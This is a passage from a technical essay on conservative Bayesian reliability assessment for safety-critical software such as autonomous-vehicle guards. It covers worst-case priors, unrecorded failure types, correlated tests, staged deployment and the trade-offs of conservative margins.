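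| Prior used | Confidence that *x* is at most 0.001 | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for confidence in the limit | 90.8% | 1 in 5,500 |
| Worst for the expected value | 96.2% | 1 in 2,000 |

An assessor who uses the second prior to answer the first question gets 96.2% and accepts the guard after 100 tests, although the correct calculation requires 830. Using the first prior to answer the second question understates the expected failure rate by a factor of 2.7. Both priors match the assessor's stated beliefs, so checking those beliefs would not reveal the mistake. A case that cites a "worst-case prior" therefore needs to state which quantity it is the worst case for.

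### When the records omit the type of failure

The guard can fail by missing a necessary stop or by stopping needlessly. Salako and Muhammad show that if its log records both only as "failure", CBI may not give a more pessimistic estimate to cover the missing detail, though an assessor might expect it to.

One example is a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors in 10 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a claimed limit. The example assumes that successive decisions are independent and that neither missed hazards nor false alarms can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. The analyses with and without failure types give identical results as long as there are no failures. If the monitor then fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the analysis that accounts for the failure's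 type requires about 10¹³ further successes to restore the assessor's confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the analysis that leaves it out.

The difference arises because the assessor has stated a belief only about the total error rate, and so cannot rule out a good monitor whose errors are nearly all missed hazards. Such a monitor would hardly ever raise a false alarm, so a single false alarm is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the type of error is ignored, the same failure counts only as one error, which a good monitor could easily have made in such a long run.

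If the assessor can give a lower limit only for the total error rate, and not for each type of error, a good monitor might never raise false alarms. One false alarm then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

The thousandfold difference applies to a very long record, and the difference is much smaller for the radar guard. Suppose that each type of error occurs at least once in a million encounters, and that the guard fails immediately after its 830 successes. It then needs about 6,100 further successes if the assessor ignores the type of failure, and about 7,700 if the assessor uses it. Ignoring the type therefore changes the requirement by about 1,600 successes, far fewer than the failure itself adds.

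When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad calculate the least confidence for every possible split and use the lowest. With two failures, the splits are two missed hazards, one of each, or two false alarms. This keeps the result conservative, but it can give much lower confidence than if the types were known, so a manufacturer has good reason to record them from the start. To classify an intervention as a false alarm, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad assume that these labels are correct, and their error rates are illustrative and not linked to crash rates.

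Popov's *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2026) criticises assessments that ignore a vehicle's operating modes. According to Salako and Muhammad, his CBI analysis left out the modes, and its results were not always more cautious than those of a Bayesian model that included them. They reply that CBI would have been conservative if it had used the modes too. That is correct, but it means that CBI is conservative only relative to the evidence and statistical model the assessor gives it.

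### Why a very long flawless run can reduce confidence

The formula for the guard assumes that encounters are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when the assessor doubts this. Its model has parameters for the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the second is higher than the first, failures and successes both cluster.

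In the extreme case, a guard either passes every test in a campaign or fails every one. This could happen if all the tests were easy in the same way, or if the equipment that detects failures were broken. A bad guard would then be about as likely to pass 100,000 tests as to pass one. The following table gives the lowest confidence that the radar guard's failure probability is at most 0.001, first if its test results are certain to be independent and then if there is a 1% prior probability that they cluster.

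| Successes in a row | Independence certain | 1% probability of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

The 1% doubt has little effect at first, but it eventually outweighs everything else. In the worst case, a good guard fails once in 10,000 encounters and would complete 100,000 without an error only about once in 22,000 attempts. Clustering, though initially unlikely, then explains the record much better.

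Confidence does not fall sharply in this way if the system might have no faults, because a perfect system always produces a flawless run. If the assessor were 90% confident that the guard was perfect, the figure in the last column would approach 98.9%. Such a belief may be reasonable for simple protection systems in nuclear plants, but it is not reasonable for a learned detector.

A few failures can also help, because an isolated failure among many successes shows that the results do not all depend on each other. With enough later successes, confidence can then approach certainty. But the extra testing may take a very long time, and if the assessor initially suspects clustering too strongly, no amount of testing will help.

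In an example from Salako and Zhao, software with a target failure probability of one in 100,000 passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047. Even a 0.35% prior probability of clustering raises that bound to 0.1. An assessor who finds such a difference should inspect the tests before running more, for example by checking that the equipment registers failures that engineers cause deliberately.

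### What more detailed beliefs can change

The confidence in the table falls so sharply partly because the assessor has stated so little about the guard's failure rate. If the assessor could also justify 10% confidence that the guard fails at most once in a million encounters, the worst-case confidence after 100,000 successes would be about 90% instead of 0.4%.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for beliefs of this kind. The aim is to estimate how likely the software is to handle its next *m* demands without failure, given a record of successes and perhaps failures. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and assigns a probability to each. Every prior that fits these probabilities defines its own inference problem, and the method finds the lowest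 probability of failure-free operation across all of them.

The solution puts all the probability in each interval at a single point. One equation determines the points that are not at the ends of intervals, so a computer has to search only a small set of candidates. As the assessor uses more and narrower intervals, the worst answer approaches the result of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete prior.

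The paper compares the method with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The requirement is about 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46 demands.

| Failures so far | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The worst case covers all priors that assign the same probabilities as the uniform prior to just three intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000. Assuming the full uniform curve instead reduces the required testing by a factor of ten when there are no failures. If the assessor chose that curve only for convenience, the reduction is unjustified.

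With only two intervals, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero. Salako and Muhammad defend this result by arguing that the assessor has offered no evidence against the possibility that the system nearly always fails. The argument is sound, but few engineers would believe a zero for software that had handled thousands of demands correctly. A zero is best read as a sign that the assessor needs to state more beliefs and support them with evidence.

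### Earning confidence in stages

A small doubt about a system can account for most of the risk of using it. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of a new type of airliner. Suppose 90% of properly certified types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10% turn out to have one in 100. Somebody who boards a newly certified type knowing nothing more about it faces an accident risk of up to about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10%. Safe flights under close monitoring then reduce this upper bound, because a type that crashed once in 100 flights would soon have an accident.

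*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how to use this when introducing new systems. The operator starts at a scale small enough to keep the risk acceptable. Each period of safe operation then helps justify a larger scale, and the operator uses conservative inference to decide how much larger.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car will never cause a serious accident in service, but cannot justify any claim about the other 10%. After a period without such an accident, the highest possible chance of one during the next stage depends on how long that stage is.

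| Next stage, compared with the distance already driven | Highest chance of a serious accident |
|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 0.4% |
| Equally long | 2.6% |
| 99 times as long | 9.5% |

A fleet that has driven 1 million km could go straight to 100 million, or could get there by repeated doubling. The chance of at least one accident is the same either way. But if the cars average one accident every million km, going straight to 100 million would lead to about 99 accidents, while a manufacturer that expands in stages can stop after the first.

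This works only if the next stage resembles the last. A fleet that doubles its distance by moving into a foggier town has the same problem as one that changes city or software version. The manufacturer must also notice failures and be willing to stop. The people on the first streets bear the greatest uncertainty, and the calculation does not make this fair.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, make a similar argument without the mathematics. They describe a circular problem in which only deployment can resolve the remaining uncertainty, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Even a manufacturer with 100 million miles of recorded driving has probably missed many dangers that each occur on average once in 100 million miles, because each has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings.

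Koopman and Wagner would therefore accept lower confidence at the start if the expected level of safety is acceptable and the developer has done all practicable validation. In return, the developer must follow rigorous engineering practice, maintain a strong safety culture and investigate near misses without waiting for crashes. They explicitly reject the argument that the initial standard can be lower because later updates will fix the faults. An assessor could enforce this by setting, before launch, the number and type of incidents that would halt the expansion.

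### The costs of being conservative

Pessimistic bounds can rank options differently from best estimates. Suppose the best estimate for an old guard is one wrong decision in 1,100, and its long record gives an upper bound of one in 1,000. The best estimate for a new guard is one in 10,000, but its shorter record gives an upper bound of one in 800. A manufacturer that compares only the bounds will keep the old guard, although the best estimates suggest it makes about nine times as many wrong decisions as the new one. The new guard may still be the wrong choice if an error rate well above its best estimate would be intolerable, but whoever decides needs both figures to weigh that risk against the expected improvement.

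Conservative assumptions also accumulate without anyone noticing. Suppose the braking car's true rate is one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million km, well within its limit of one in 3.85 million. Five teams each double a different input to be safe, and the estimated collision rate is proportional to each input. The final estimate is therefore 32 times too high, at one collision in about 310,000 km. That is about twelve times the limit, so the car fails. Each team's caution looks reasonable in its own report. A manager who suspects excessive caution may then remove a margin that was covering a real gap, such as the missing data on thick fog. If each team reported its best estimate and its margin separately, the manager could see how much caution the total contained and where it came from.

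The most serious objection is that high standards of proof can keep a safer system off the road. Koopman and Wagner cite a RAND Corporation study, *The Enemy of Good*, that estimated the harm from waiting for nearly perfect automated vehicles. They note that the study assumed perfect knowledge of the vehicles' safety at launch, which manufacturers do not have.

In an invented example that includes that uncertainty, human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year. Replacing them with an automated fleet has an 80% chance of reducing the deaths to 50 a year and a 20% chance of increasing them to 200. The expected number with the fleet is 80, so waiting a year for better evidence would result in 20 more deaths on average. If the operator could recognise a bad fleet and withdraw it within three months, the expected number for the year would fall to 65. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the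 case for an early launch, and a manufacturer without it has a much weaker claim that caution leads to more deaths.

*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that the public would not accept a dramatic rise in deaths among schoolchildren even if total deaths fell. To meet this objection, a manufacturer needs separate estimates for children and other vulnerable groups. Each group accounts for only part of the driving evidence, so its upper bound will be looser than the one for the whole population. The manufacturer may therefore have to restrict where the car drives until the evidence improves.
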